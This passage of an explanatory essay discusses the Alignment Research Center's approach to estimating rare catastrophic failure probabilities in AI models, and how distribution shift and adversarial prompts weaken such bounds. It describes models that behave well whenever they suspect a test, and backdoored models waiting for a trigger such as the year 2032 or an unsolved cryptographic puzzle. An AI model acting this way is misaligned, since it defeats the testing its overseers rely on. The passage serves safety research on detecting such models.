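Even if this programme fully succeeded, it would produce estimates rather than guarantees. The Alignment Research Center gives an example. Suppose half of the functions in some class never output 1, and the other half output 1 for exactly one of N possible inputs. If telling the two groups apart is computationally infeasible, a reasonable estimate of the probability that a function outputs 1 on a random input is 1/(2N). This is correct on average over the class, but the true probability for any particular function is either 0 or 1/N, so the estimate is too low to be an upper bound for half of the functions.

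A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem entirely, because accurately estimating such probabilities is at least NP-hard in general. NP-hard problems have no known efficient method that always works, and most researchers think none exists. Training also selects networks, so the average over random networks may be a poor guide to a trained one. The center itself says that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its risk.

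Approximations can also miss dependence between layers. The center imagines a first layer that computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and a second layer that computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that summarises each layer separately would treat them as independent coin tosses and estimate a 50% chance of agreement. The center calls layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed for this reason, and thinks a better method would have to consider all the layers together.

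The algorithm does not have to check that its explanation is true either. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center argues that this is acceptable if the process that produces explanations is accurate on average over the randomness of training. A developer would then be relying on that process for their particular network. A regulator who wanted independent assurance would need an explanation that someone could verify, but the center expects that meeting this requirement would take too much computation in practice.

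The center replies that rough estimates would be enough for its main purpose, detecting models that pretend to be safe. A catastrophic action is usually too complex to happen by accident. A model that would take one deliberately, but behaves well whenever it suspects a test, should occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its probability of catastrophe in testing would then be far higher than a safe model's, even if still too small to detect by sampling. The argument is plausible for a model that has to guess whether it is being tested, but it fails if the model can wait for a signal that the testers can't produce.

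### When the prompts change

Any bound on a failure probability, even a proven one, applies to a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose inputs follow a distribution D in testing and another, D′, in use. If no input is more than M times as likely under D′ as under D, then each input contributes at most M times as much to the probability of failure, so the total is at most M times as large. If M is one million, a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in testing could have one as high as 10⁻³ in use. By the rule of three, even this weak guarantee would take three billion trials without a failure.

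Two distributions can be close on average and still give very different failure probabilities. Even if the relative entropy of D′ with respect to D is only 1, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ under D can rise to almost 6% under D′. This happens if D′ puts that much of its weight on the inputs that cause failures and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged.

A moderate M is credible when the operator controls what users can enter. Suppose a medical service accepts only combinations from a menu, and each combination had a probability of at least one in 10,000 in testing. No change in demand can then make any combination more than 10,000 times as likely. A moderate M can also be reasonable if only the proportions of known groups change. If Welsh prompts rise from 0.1% of the total to 10%, M is 100, provided that Welsh speakers keep asking the same things.

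With free text from adversarial users, however, M can be too large for the bound to be useful. If the test distribution gave a particular 20-token string a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴, and one message in a million later contains it, M is 10⁸⁸. The bound is still true, but it is far above one, so it doesn't limit the failure probability. If the test distribution gave the string zero probability, no finite M exists. Hilton describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who thought of this could put the date in their prompts, but they can't include every signal that a model might recognise. The Alignment Research Center's example of a signal they can't include is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet.

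A limit on an adversary's effort is easier to justify than a limit on how common each prompt becomes. Suppose an attacker searches the same way as the red team, and each attempt has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of finding a prompt that causes harm. The probability that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is then at most 10⁻³. Operators can limit attempts per account and estimate how many accounts an attacker could afford. The bound on the probability of success no longer holds if attackers have a better search method than the red team, practise on a similar model that the operator doesn't control, or share prompts that work.
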